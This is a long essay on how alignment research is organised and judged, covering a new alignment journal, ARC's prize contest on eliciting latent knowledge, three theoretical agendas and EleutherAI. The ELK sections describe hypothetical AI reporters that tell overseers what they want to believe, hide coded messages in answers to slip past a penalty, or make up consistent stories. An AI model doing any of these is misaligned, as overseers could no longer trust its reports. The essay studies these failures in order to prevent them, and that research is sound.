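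The editors want automation to save them time. Their first priority is to have language models suggest reviewers, since a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of an editor's time. They also want software that flags errors an editor can easily confirm. They may give reviewers an AI-written report, but only after the reviewers have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first judgement.

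The editors base some of these plans on a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that went to full review, for less than $1 each. Survey respondents rated its reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. Of the reviewers, 46.6% said it caught problems that humans would struggle to find, and 49.4% said it missed things humans would notice. It was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, although current models may be better at this. Judging importance is most of a referee's job on a conceptual paper, so this is the result the editors most need retested with newer systems.

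### What the journal will and won't review

By September 2026 the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors, who make the scholarly decisions, and seven advisers. Most of the editors are academics, but one, Vanessa Kosoy, works at small nonprofits on a mathematical theory of safe agents. The advisers include Krakovna, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. Charitable funds pay for the journal. When a reader asked about money from AI companies, Riedel replied that the money was not worth the risk of bias or the appearance of it.

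The editors want work that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. This could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They judge papers on correctness, on insight into intelligent systems, and on whether the paper is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Strict novelty isn't essential, so a good synthesis of existing work can qualify. They will normally reject new benchmarks, surveys without deep synthesis, and reports of findings about a model's internals if the report makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

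They also ask for more negative results, including impossibility theorems, refutations of published work, and failed attempts to formalize an idea when the author can explain why they failed. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts anywhere, so several independent researchers could each spend months on the same dead end. A reviewed account of the first failure would save later researchers that time and give its author something to show a funder.

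Despite the call for refutations, the journal's organizers told a reader that they had no plans yet to publish repetitions of experiments, because they wanted a narrow, theoretical scope at first. Another reader suggested accepting experiments based on their design, before anyone knows the results, so that disappointing results still get published. Riedel thought the bias against publishing such results was less of a problem in foundational work than in psychology. He accepted that authors can report results selectively, but pointed out that if one journal demanded plans in advance, they could publish in another. So for now the journal does little about the lack of independent checks that worries Navaie, at least for experiments.

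The hardest objection came from a reader who thought that most key questions in alignment are philosophical and still lack basic concepts. This reader asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy that was unclear even to its author but aimed at what mattered most. Riedel called scope "a big question". He said the journal could review a subject only if it had a good editor for it, and that publishing work with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". But he also said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters, and asked for a list of philosophical papers that could serve as models.

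The scope announced later includes moral philosophy and precise conceptual arguments. It excludes essays that propose an agenda or defend a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. This exclusion makes sense for a journal, because reviewers can't properly assess an argument that is too vague to be shown wrong. But researchers still looking for the right question will often have nothing more precise to offer. Early conceptual work will therefore probably stay on the forums, where criticism depends on who happens to read it, until someone makes it precise enough for the journal. The journal also requires a copy on a recognized preprint server, so a forum post alone isn't enough.

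MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal opened submissions to everyone on 22 October 2026. At that point it had published no papers and had four under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. One of the four extends an earlier theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them. Under that theorem, a sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its world. Another paper examines when optimizing an imperfect version of human values leads to disaster.

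## An open prize contest on a hard conceptual problem

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had started the year before, tried judging early conceptual work without a journal. It published a problem it couldn't solve, invited proposals from anyone, and looked for a case where each proposal would fail. People could win money without solving the problem.

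### A diamond and a camera

ARC calls the problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system follows a given plan. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system then searches for plans that lead to such videos.

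A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond while a picture of it hangs in front of the camera, and the forecast video would look fine. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the picture into account. Anyone who could read this latent knowledge would reject the plan.

An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People can supply correct answers only when they are sure what happened, so training has to use easy cases. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it in human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

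| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, pedestal visibly empty | No | No | Yes |
| Diamond gone, camera shows a picture of it | No | Yes | No, because people would label it wrongly |

More labels of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. If a few labels are wrong, the human simulator actually does better, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

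Translation may also be harder to learn than imitating a person. A predictor might store what is at every point in space, while people think in terms like "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". Converting the first into the second is easy when describing where a diamond is. It could be much harder if the predictor represents the world in a way very foreign to people, and training could then produce imitation instead.

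### Judging by counterexample

Christiano and colleagues treat research on this problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" then describes a possible world, including the predictor's inner workings, in which that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The world must be consistent but can be unlikely. The builder wins if nobody can find such a world despite trying hard.

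*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the rules for a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC listed the counterexamples it already had. A strategy would win $5,000 if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered that also looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. When several people submitted a similar idea, the judges could post it with a counterexample that later entries also had to overcome. Entrants could ask basic questions in public or email an outline to check whether they were on the right track.

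This standard gives people who disagree about almost everything else something definite to discuss. Anyone can examine a described world and check whether the strategy fails there. But a counterexample shows only that a strategy can fail, and it might still work on every network people actually train. One entrant later wrote that it would be more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk. Christiano and colleagues thought that simple test cases let them work faster, and that the messiness of real networks would, if anything, make honest reporting harder.

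### A winning idea and how it fails

Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. His idea starts from a thief who hides each theft behind a screen showing a film of the diamond. Suppose the thief makes ten attempts. The screen takes one second to go up on the first, and that time halves with each attempt, to 1/512 of a second on the tenth. A camera that takes 300 frames a second would catch the screen going up in the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen could go up between two frames.

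In all ten attempts, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports the same in the first nine but says the diamond is safe in the tenth, although the ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical. Marks therefore proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. The training process could measure how much the world has changed by comparing the predictor's internal states.

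The judges replied with the example of a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "The diamond is not in the vault" differ by one short word, so the two internal states are close, but the honest answers are opposite. The penalty would then apply to the direct translator and could favour the human simulator.

Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly doesn't clearly help, because the world itself has sudden jumps. For example, a ball rolling slightly faster may go over an edge instead of stopping short of it. Nobody sent ARC a definition of a small change that avoided these difficulties, and ARC didn't find one itself. Marks's strategy failed, but the exchange clarified what a better version would need.

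### What 197 proposals contained

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes therefore averaged about $7,800.

The winning ideas fell into six families. The number of entries in each comes from ARC's list of winners, which has 29 entries.

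| Strategy | Entries | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI system | 16 | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalize the reporter for using too much of the predictor's state | 6 | Predicting human belief may take less information than finding the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | A stronger predictor may start working in an entirely new way |
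| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression may itself involve simulating a person |
| Penalize sudden changes in the answers | 1 | Small internal changes can reverse the meaning |
| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check that the others make sense | 1 | The reporter detects the alteration and makes up a consistent story |

*ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, 2022), an entry from the largest family, proposes making the predictor rely on the reporter's answers. A human simulator passes on only what a person would believe, so when a good forecast needs more than human understanding, the predictor would make worse forecasts with a human simulator than with a direct translator.

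However, a reporter could pass extra information in code. If it can phrase each of ten answers in two ways, it can send any of 1,024 messages without changing what the answers mean to a person. Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalizing long or needlessly varied answers. The judges then described a reporter that puts its code into claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. *ELK contest submission* acknowledges that the penalty doesn't solve this problem in general.

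ARC wrote that "several" submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but gave no number. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered. ARC had promised $50,000 for a sufficiently promising unfamiliar idea and paid nobody more than $20,000, so by its own rule it didn't think it had received one.

The judges could also be wrong. One entrant, who had received an honorable mention, argued in the comments that the published counterexample didn't apply. After several exchanges, the judge realized he or she had been looking at a different submission by the same person. The judge agreed that this version was more promising than some others in its family and sketched another objection, but admitted that the objection was not yet a formal counterexample. ARC, which alone could award the prizes, had warned that it had probably made plenty of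 mistakes and had no time to correct them.

### What became of the problem

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, toward either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Soon after the contest, a member of ARC put the chance of a complete solution at about one in three. Later that year, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas and Eli called work on the problem one of the most promising approaches to alignment but doubted that a solution existed even in theory. They counted three researchers at ARC.

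The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took its next major step with *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which didn't come from any of the six families. The paper is about an open problem that had become central to ARC's approach. To presume independence is to estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until there is a reason not to. If two alarms each fail once in a thousand nights, a first estimate is that both fail on the same night once in a million nights. Learning that they share a power cable should raise that estimate. ARC wanted a general method for making and revising such estimates.

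By 2026 this had grown into a plan for predicting a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) explains that ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, then train the model to reduce that estimate. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. ARC's method is meant to work without any examples of failure.

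Christiano returned that year as ARC's executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, but expects that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within a year. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The original problem is still open. In 2026 Anthropic used it as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise, unlike failures that researchers can measure with public benchmarks.

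Other people took up the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an experimental project on it, and MATS fellows tested ways to extract secrets from models that researchers had trained to hide them. The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. The researchers already knew the secrets, so they could tell whether a technique had worked, whereas in ARC's hardest cases no person knows the answer. This work is useful, but it builds more on the 2021 report than on the contest entries.

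### Finding people or finding ideas

One of ARC's two aims was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, which the rules describe as "a major purpose" of the contest. In 2026 ARC described its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its research. What happened to the ideas also suggests that the contest did more to teach people about the problem than to solve it.

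Marks is the best example. He writes in *Samuel Marks* that he finished a doctorate at Harvard in 2023, in a branch of pure mathematics far from machine learning. According to MATS, he now leads a team at Anthropic that tries to oversee AI systems by examining how they reach their answers. The team works on detecting lies that are hard to spot from a model's answers alone, among other problems, which is close to the subject of the contest. Another entrant recalled weekend retreats on the contest problem, and a friend who came to Berkeley to work on it and later joined Anthropic.

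These cases don't show how many people the contest brought in. Jacob Hilton, another first-round winner, became ARC's vice president of research, but he already worked at OpenAI when he entered. Krakovna was at DeepMind. Some of the others might have joined the field anyway. A fair test would follow all the winners and compare them with people who narrowly missed a prize. Still, the contest wouldn't have needed many recruits to be worthwhile, since $274,000 is only about three years of the income Wentworth expected from grants in 2021. (Wentworth also uses this problem in his argument that alignment researchers drift toward easy ones.)

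The experience of Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, can support either reading. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky (2022) recommended entering partly for what people would learn. He spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board, so a newcomer could quickly learn to write winning proposals. But he didn't think his proposals were substantive progress on alignment, which suggests that a prize mainly showed that the entrant had understood the problem.

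Research on innovation contests gives more reason to expect new ideas from outsiders. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to more than 12,000 scientists. People were more likely to find a winning solution when their field was further from the problem's. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests. Extra competitors reduced everyone's effort but improved the chance of an exceptional solution on the most uncertain problems.

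Marks fits this pattern because he is a mathematician and his entry was the only one listed in its family. Most of the other entries don't, because they resembled one another and ARC's earlier work. One likely reason is that the entrants had all studied the same long report, with its examples and list of failed strategies. ARC might have received more varied ideas by asking some people for proposals before they read the report, though many of those proposals would have failed for reasons ARC already knew. A company can also test a proposed chemical in a laboratory to see whether an outsider's odd idea works, while in ARC's contest an odd idea first had to make sense to the judges.

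### A later contest with a score

ARC's second large contest largely removed the need for such judgement. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants receive the weights of a small random neural network and must estimate its average output with limited computation. The entrant with the smallest error wins, and any method is allowed, including unlimited help from language models. ARC strongly expected that the best possible methods would use the network's structure rather than run it on many random inputs.

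The scores could count against ARC's expectation, and at first they did. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling, which means running the network on chosen inputs. The organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase to give other methods a better chance. The change is reasonable if the aim is to develop those methods, but it means a second-phase win for them is weaker evidence for ARC's expectation. ARC also has to show that what it learns from random networks applies to trained ones, which the contest's scores can't measure.

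Scores also changed what contestants shared. In 2022 one winner asked ARC to give a quarter of his prize money to someone whose comment had helped him. In the discussion of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he said he looked forward to building on other people's ideas in the open. In 2026 a contestant checked 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had beaten the contestant's own score, almost none with a public explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1*, compiled by another participant from published methods, attributes this to the incentives, because explaining a good method helps rivals beat it. ARC offered separate prizes for written accounts of new methods, which gave people some reason to explain them.

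## Three long-running theories of alignment

ARC's contestants spent a few weeks on a problem someone else had defined. Other theorists have followed a single idea for years. Three of their research agendas (natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory) have lasted long enough to show whether the results accumulate.

Much early theory of this kind came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a MIRI strategy update (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people, then turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy program, which its leaders said in 2020 had "largely failed". It made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023 and parted with its Agent Foundations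 team in June 2024. In the comments on that month's newsletter, MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the research to support it, although he was still glad it existed. Team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been unemployed for over a month and had no funding yet. A new network, AFFINE, applied for money on behalf of several former members but got little. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee called the team "a slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is a colleague's opinion, but MIRI's decision isn't strong evidence against the theory either, since its leaders mainly thought alignment research of every kind was going too slowly.

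### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's agenda starts from a guess that very different minds in the same world will settle on many of the same concepts. If this is true of AI systems, people could hope to find a concept like "diamond" inside an AI's model of the world. ARC's worst case, a predictor that represents the world in a way very foreign to people, would then be less likely.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a precise version of part of this. A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain observations. For example, temperature explains why two thermometers agree. A natural latent has two properties, which are easiest to see with cards.

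Suppose a machine picks red or blue with equal chance, then prints two cards in that colour, each with its own random number from 1 to 8. The colour explains everything the cards have in common, so once you know it, seeing one card doesn't help you predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. You can also read the colour off either card alone, which they call redundancy. The colour has both properties, so it is a natural latent. "The colour plus the number on the first card" satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because someone who sees only the second card can't tell which of eight equally likely numbers is on the first, and so is missing three bits.

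Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the cards. The main theorem assumes that they agree on what the two observations are, make the same predictions about them, and each have a latent that explains everything the observations have in common. It assumes nothing else about Bob's concepts. Alice can then guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short in the exact case. The two cards are independent given Bob's latent, so if that latent didn't determine the colour, the cards would sometimes differ in colour. They never do, so his latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob may use either card as his latent. For the guarantee to hold for both choices, Alice's latent must satisfy redundancy, meaning that each card alone determines it.

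The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

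The theorem applies only when there is a natural latent, and many pairs of observations have none. A father's height and his son's are related, for example, but nobody can work out exactly what they have in common from either height alone. An AI system might also predict the observations better than people do, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Even when it applies, someone has to determine which human word matches which latent.

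Wentworth and Lorell did this work on grants from two charitable funds, the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They list their LessWrong profiles where most authors would list a university. They cite others' evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. This evidence supports the original guess but doesn't test the theorem, and *Natural Latents* reports no experiment on a trained network.

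Outsiders have read the mathematics closely enough to correct it. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted a related proof about whether a latent stays nearly redundant when it is redrawn at random from the observations. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that it was wrong, and Lorell published a repaired version that measures the error differently. Finding out whether the concepts people care about, such as honesty or harm, are natural latents is much harder than checking a proof.

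### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of LessWrong posts in 2020. It deals with learning when the true hypothesis is not among those the learner considers.

Suppose an ordinary Bayesian learner bets on a coin and considers two hypotheses: the chance of heads is always 60%, or it is always 30%. The chance actually alternates between 40% and 60%. After 100 flips, 50 of them heads, a learner that began with even odds favours the 60% hypothesis by almost 800 to 1. It will take a bet that pays $1 on heads and costs $1.20 on tails, expecting to gain about 12 cents a flip. It actually loses 10 cents a flip on average, and it becomes more confident in the 60% hypothesis as it sees more data.

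A longer list of hypotheses would fix this example but not the general problem, because the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates this with a game. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain set. But a strategy that does well against everything in the set may not belong to it. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice faces one she never considered.

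An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. It might hold only that the chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and may change from flip to flip. This hypothesis is true, although it doesn't say what the coin will do next. In general, a hypothesis *h* gives a set of probability distributions, *h*(*x*), for each action *x*. The value of the action is its worst case:

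*v*(*x*) = the lowest expected reward under any distribution in *h*(*x*)

The learner prefers the action with the highest value. In the worst case, the bet on heads loses 32 cents a flip, so the learner turns it down.

The learner also has to find out which hypothesis is true. Its regret after *T* rounds is *T* times the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis, minus its expected total reward. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes a learner whose regret grows like √*T* on a large class of problems. If the regret were exactly √*T*, it would average 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million.

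Worst-case reasoning is less pessimistic than it sounds, because several hypotheses can be true at once, some more informative than others. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) note that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis must do about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. They also extend a measure that academic theorists use for how hard it is to learn while acting. They use it to improve Kosoy's 2024 regret bound, which now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the class of hypotheses rather than to the square of that number. They leave open how long the calculations would take.

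Kosoy and Pathak took up that question. Their simplest learner repeats one action for a block of rounds, averages the results to reduce noise, and checks whether the average fits its model of what can happen. If it doesn't, the learner broadens the model. It then takes the action with the best worst case under that model. A refined version runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem, but it works only when actions and outcomes obey simple linear rules. Several small generalizations turned out to be NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any of them would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Later researchers therefore know that these cases need a new idea.

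Fifteen newcomers in a mentoring program called SPAR, nearly all with university affiliations, tested the theory in code. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for very small problems.

In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one paying out 30% of the time and the other 70%. In a "risky" world, the 70% machine also sometimes deducts 1,000 points. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability that its world is risky, while an infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and guards against both possibilities.

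| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat only the Bayesian agent that was almost certain of something false. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times higher. That much caution is reasonable if catastrophes are unbearable and nobody can assign them a sensible probability, but it would make an assistant very timid.

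The group also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the agent to leave an open box alone. The agent made the choice that pays better on average, but its programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The work has slowly moved toward academic learning theory. Kosoy now lists the Technion, an Israeli university, as an affiliation alongside the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, where Appel and Pathak also work. Most of the main results still come from this small group. Aryal and colleagues show that newcomers can learn to use the theory with a mentor's help, which is different from extending it.

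### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory began as academic mathematics. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of a trained network's complexity.

Watanabe's alternative, the learning coefficient, measures how much room there is around a good solution. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss (a measure of its error) is *a*² + *b*². The settings with a loss below a small number *ε* fill a circle of area π*ε*, so halving *ε* halves the area. If the loss is *a*²*b*⁴ instead, it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The area near the origin then shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^(1/4), so halving *ε* removes only about 16% of it. The learning coefficient, *λ*, is the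 exponent on *ε*, so it is 1 for the first model and 1/4 for the second. Both models have two weights, but the second is simpler in the sense that it takes less information to specify a setting that works.

This matters because of how a Bayesian learner compares solutions. With *n* pieces of data, it prefers the solution with the lower value of

*n* × loss + *λ* × log *n*

if we ignore smaller terms. When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient wins. With 1,000 pieces of data, a difference of 3/4 makes it about 178 times more probable. A simpler solution can also win for a while despite being less accurate. Suppose its loss is 0.01 higher and its coefficient is 5 lower. At *n* = 1,000 the extra loss costs 10 and the simplicity saves about 35, so the simpler solution is ahead. At *n* = 10,000 the figures are 100 and 46, and the learner switches to the accurate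 one. Researchers hope that changes like this explain why networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly.

However, developers train networks with gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It may favour the same solutions, but this is still a hypothesis. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) supports the hypothesis for a noisy form of gradient descent with small steps, which drifts toward the more degenerate solutions, and the pull strengthens as it gets closer. But the result requires very smooth functions, and many networks use activation functions that aren't smooth enough.

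Alignment researchers took up the theory through informal channels. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, worked on it with people outside universities, including Jesse Hoogland, who had studied physics and who co-founded the nonprofit Timaeus in October 2023. Timaeus started with four people and $145,000. At first, its members worked together mainly through online seminars and a chat server, and met in person at workshops. In its first progress report, Timaeus named two things that could have gone wrong: nobody might have been able to estimate the theory's main quantities in large networks, and the theory's predictions might have failed in realistic models.

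Lau, Furman and colleagues had already started on the first problem in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Their method moves a trained network's weights at random while pulling them back toward their starting point, and measures how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. They checked the estimates on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true value is known. In an image classifier, training settings that lowered the coefficient also improved accuracy on new images.

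Estimates of this kind are easy to get wrong. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) treats them as reliable for ranking solutions but warns that the correct value can be hard to get, because the weights may move to a different solution if the step size is badly chosen. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) found that settings chosen for one network didn't carry over to another, and that the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

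Even so, people have used the method widely enough to expose these faults. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapted it to the individual components of a language model. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) applied it to networks that first memorize their training data and only much later learn the general rule. Its references include a LessWrong post and a hackathon project as well as Watanabe's books, so some of the informal work was useful.

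The experiments most relevant to alignment are in Wang and Murfet (2026), *Patterning*. They trained small networks to judge strings of brackets. A network could learn to check that every bracket closes properly, or just that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules give the right answer on all the training data, but they give different answers for a string like ")(". Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affects the learning coefficient of each rule, then reweighted the examples to make the unwanted rule more complex. More of the networks then learned the other rule. In a language model with three million parameters, they used a similar method to make a circuit that continues repeated patterns develop sooner or later.

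Developers face the same problem when a model that shares their aims would pass all the same tests as a model that only imitates them. But Wang and Murfet knew both rules in the bracket task in advance, and nobody has a comparable description of honest and deceptive reasoning in a large model.

Timaeus has since become a more conventional organization. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000 for its running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), and Murfet left academia that year to direct its research. Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for 2025, and reported applying its methods to models with billions of parameters. By January 2026 it had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, and was hiring researchers who didn't need to know the theory in depth. An informal network brought the mathematics into alignment, but much of the growth since then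 has come from a salaried team with a research director.

### ILIAD

Researchers on these agendas live far apart and use mathematics that few others know. Many of them meet at ILIAD, a five-day conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, held in Berkeley every summer since 2024. The speakers announced for the first ILIAD included Wentworth, Kosoy, Murfet, Hoogland and Scott Garrabrant of the former MIRI team. Any attendee can propose and lead a session. Tickets are free, and attendees can apply for help with travel and accommodation, which matters to researchers without an employer.

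The organizers expected more than 100 people in 2024 and 150 to 200 in August 2026. They have also begun offering short courses and a three-month mentored fellowship in applied mathematics for alignment. It's less clear that the agendas draw on one another's results. *Natural Latents*, published days after the 2025 conference, cites five works, none of them on infra-Bayesianism or singular learning theory.

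### The complaint that theory ignores real systems

In March 2026 Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told an audience in London that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how developers train and deploy modern systems. According to the organizers' summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, he thought theory was most useful when it addressed subjects practitioners care about, made testable predictions, offered concrete solutions, and allowed for the cost and difficulty of implementing them.

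Singular learning theory comes closest to meeting these standards, since researchers have tested its predictions on real networks and used it to change what small ones learn. Infra-Bayesianism does worse because its only working agent plays games with two options, although Kosoy and Pathak take computing requirements seriously. The theory of natural latents gives researchers something definite to look for inside a network, but Wentworth and Lorell's examples are coins, dice and gases.

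Theorists reply that the most dangerous systems don't exist yet, and success on present models may not carry over to them. They also argue that far fewer people work on theory than on experiments, so an additional theorist contributes more than an additional experimenter would. A reader of MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If so, their failure so far is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted.

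This is a good reason not to give up on theory in general, but people could use it to excuse any particular theory indefinitely. Some theorists accept that trying an idea on a real network is one of the main ways to discover that you have been fooling yourself. Timaeus's early list of what could go wrong is a useful example, because outsiders could learn from it which results should lower their confidence. Wentworth and Lorell could do the same by naming a human concept that ought to be a natural latent in a particular language model, and saying what measurement would show that it isn't.

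## Experiments by informal groups

A researcher needs a language model's weights to look for a concept like honesty inside it. In 2020 the best-known large model was OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI kept its weights private. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a chat server for people who wanted to build a public equivalent, and the group became EleutherAI.

### A laboratory on a chat server

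Most of EleutherAI's early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, as Phang, Bradley and colleagues recall in *EleutherAI* (2022). The group had no formal membership. Nearly all discussion took place in public text channels, so newcomers could read how a project had developed before offering to help.

Nobody assigned topics. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, recruited volunteers if others were interested, and asked for a share of the group's computing power once the plan was clear. Donors supplied the computing power. Leahy had free use of Google's AI chips through a research program, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent processors for free. In return, EleutherAI (2021) promised to thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the model's weights and try to make a cheaper version.

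EleutherAI released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training models, and then a series of increasingly large models. The last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters and was for a time the largest open language model. The group also built a standard tool for testing models. Without one, two groups could disagree about which model was better just because they had graded them differently. On one multiple-choice test, grading a model on the text of the right answer instead of its letter raised the score about as much as increasing its size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

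EleutherAI nearly collapsed after releasing GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Leahy and Black left to start the alignment company Conjecture, Gao joined OpenAI, and most of the people who worked on image generation went to Stability AI. Those who remained followed the activity elsewhere, which made the server even quieter. EleutherAI later explained that it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Volunteers had also been losing interest partway through projects, and nobody could make them do the boring parts.

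Stella Biderman, another leading member, spent that summer planning a nonprofit, which EleutherAI formed in early 2023. By then more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Its server is still public, but EleutherAI asks people who want to learn about AI research to mostly observe. Like Timaeus, it began as a loose group and needed salaries to keep going.

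EleutherAI's experience also shows that sharing models isn't enough to get people to use them. The group offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, and received no serious requests. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a family of mostly much smaller models designed for studying how models change during training. Two papers cited Pythia within a week. One of the methods described below depended on its smallest models, which researchers could run on very modest equipment.

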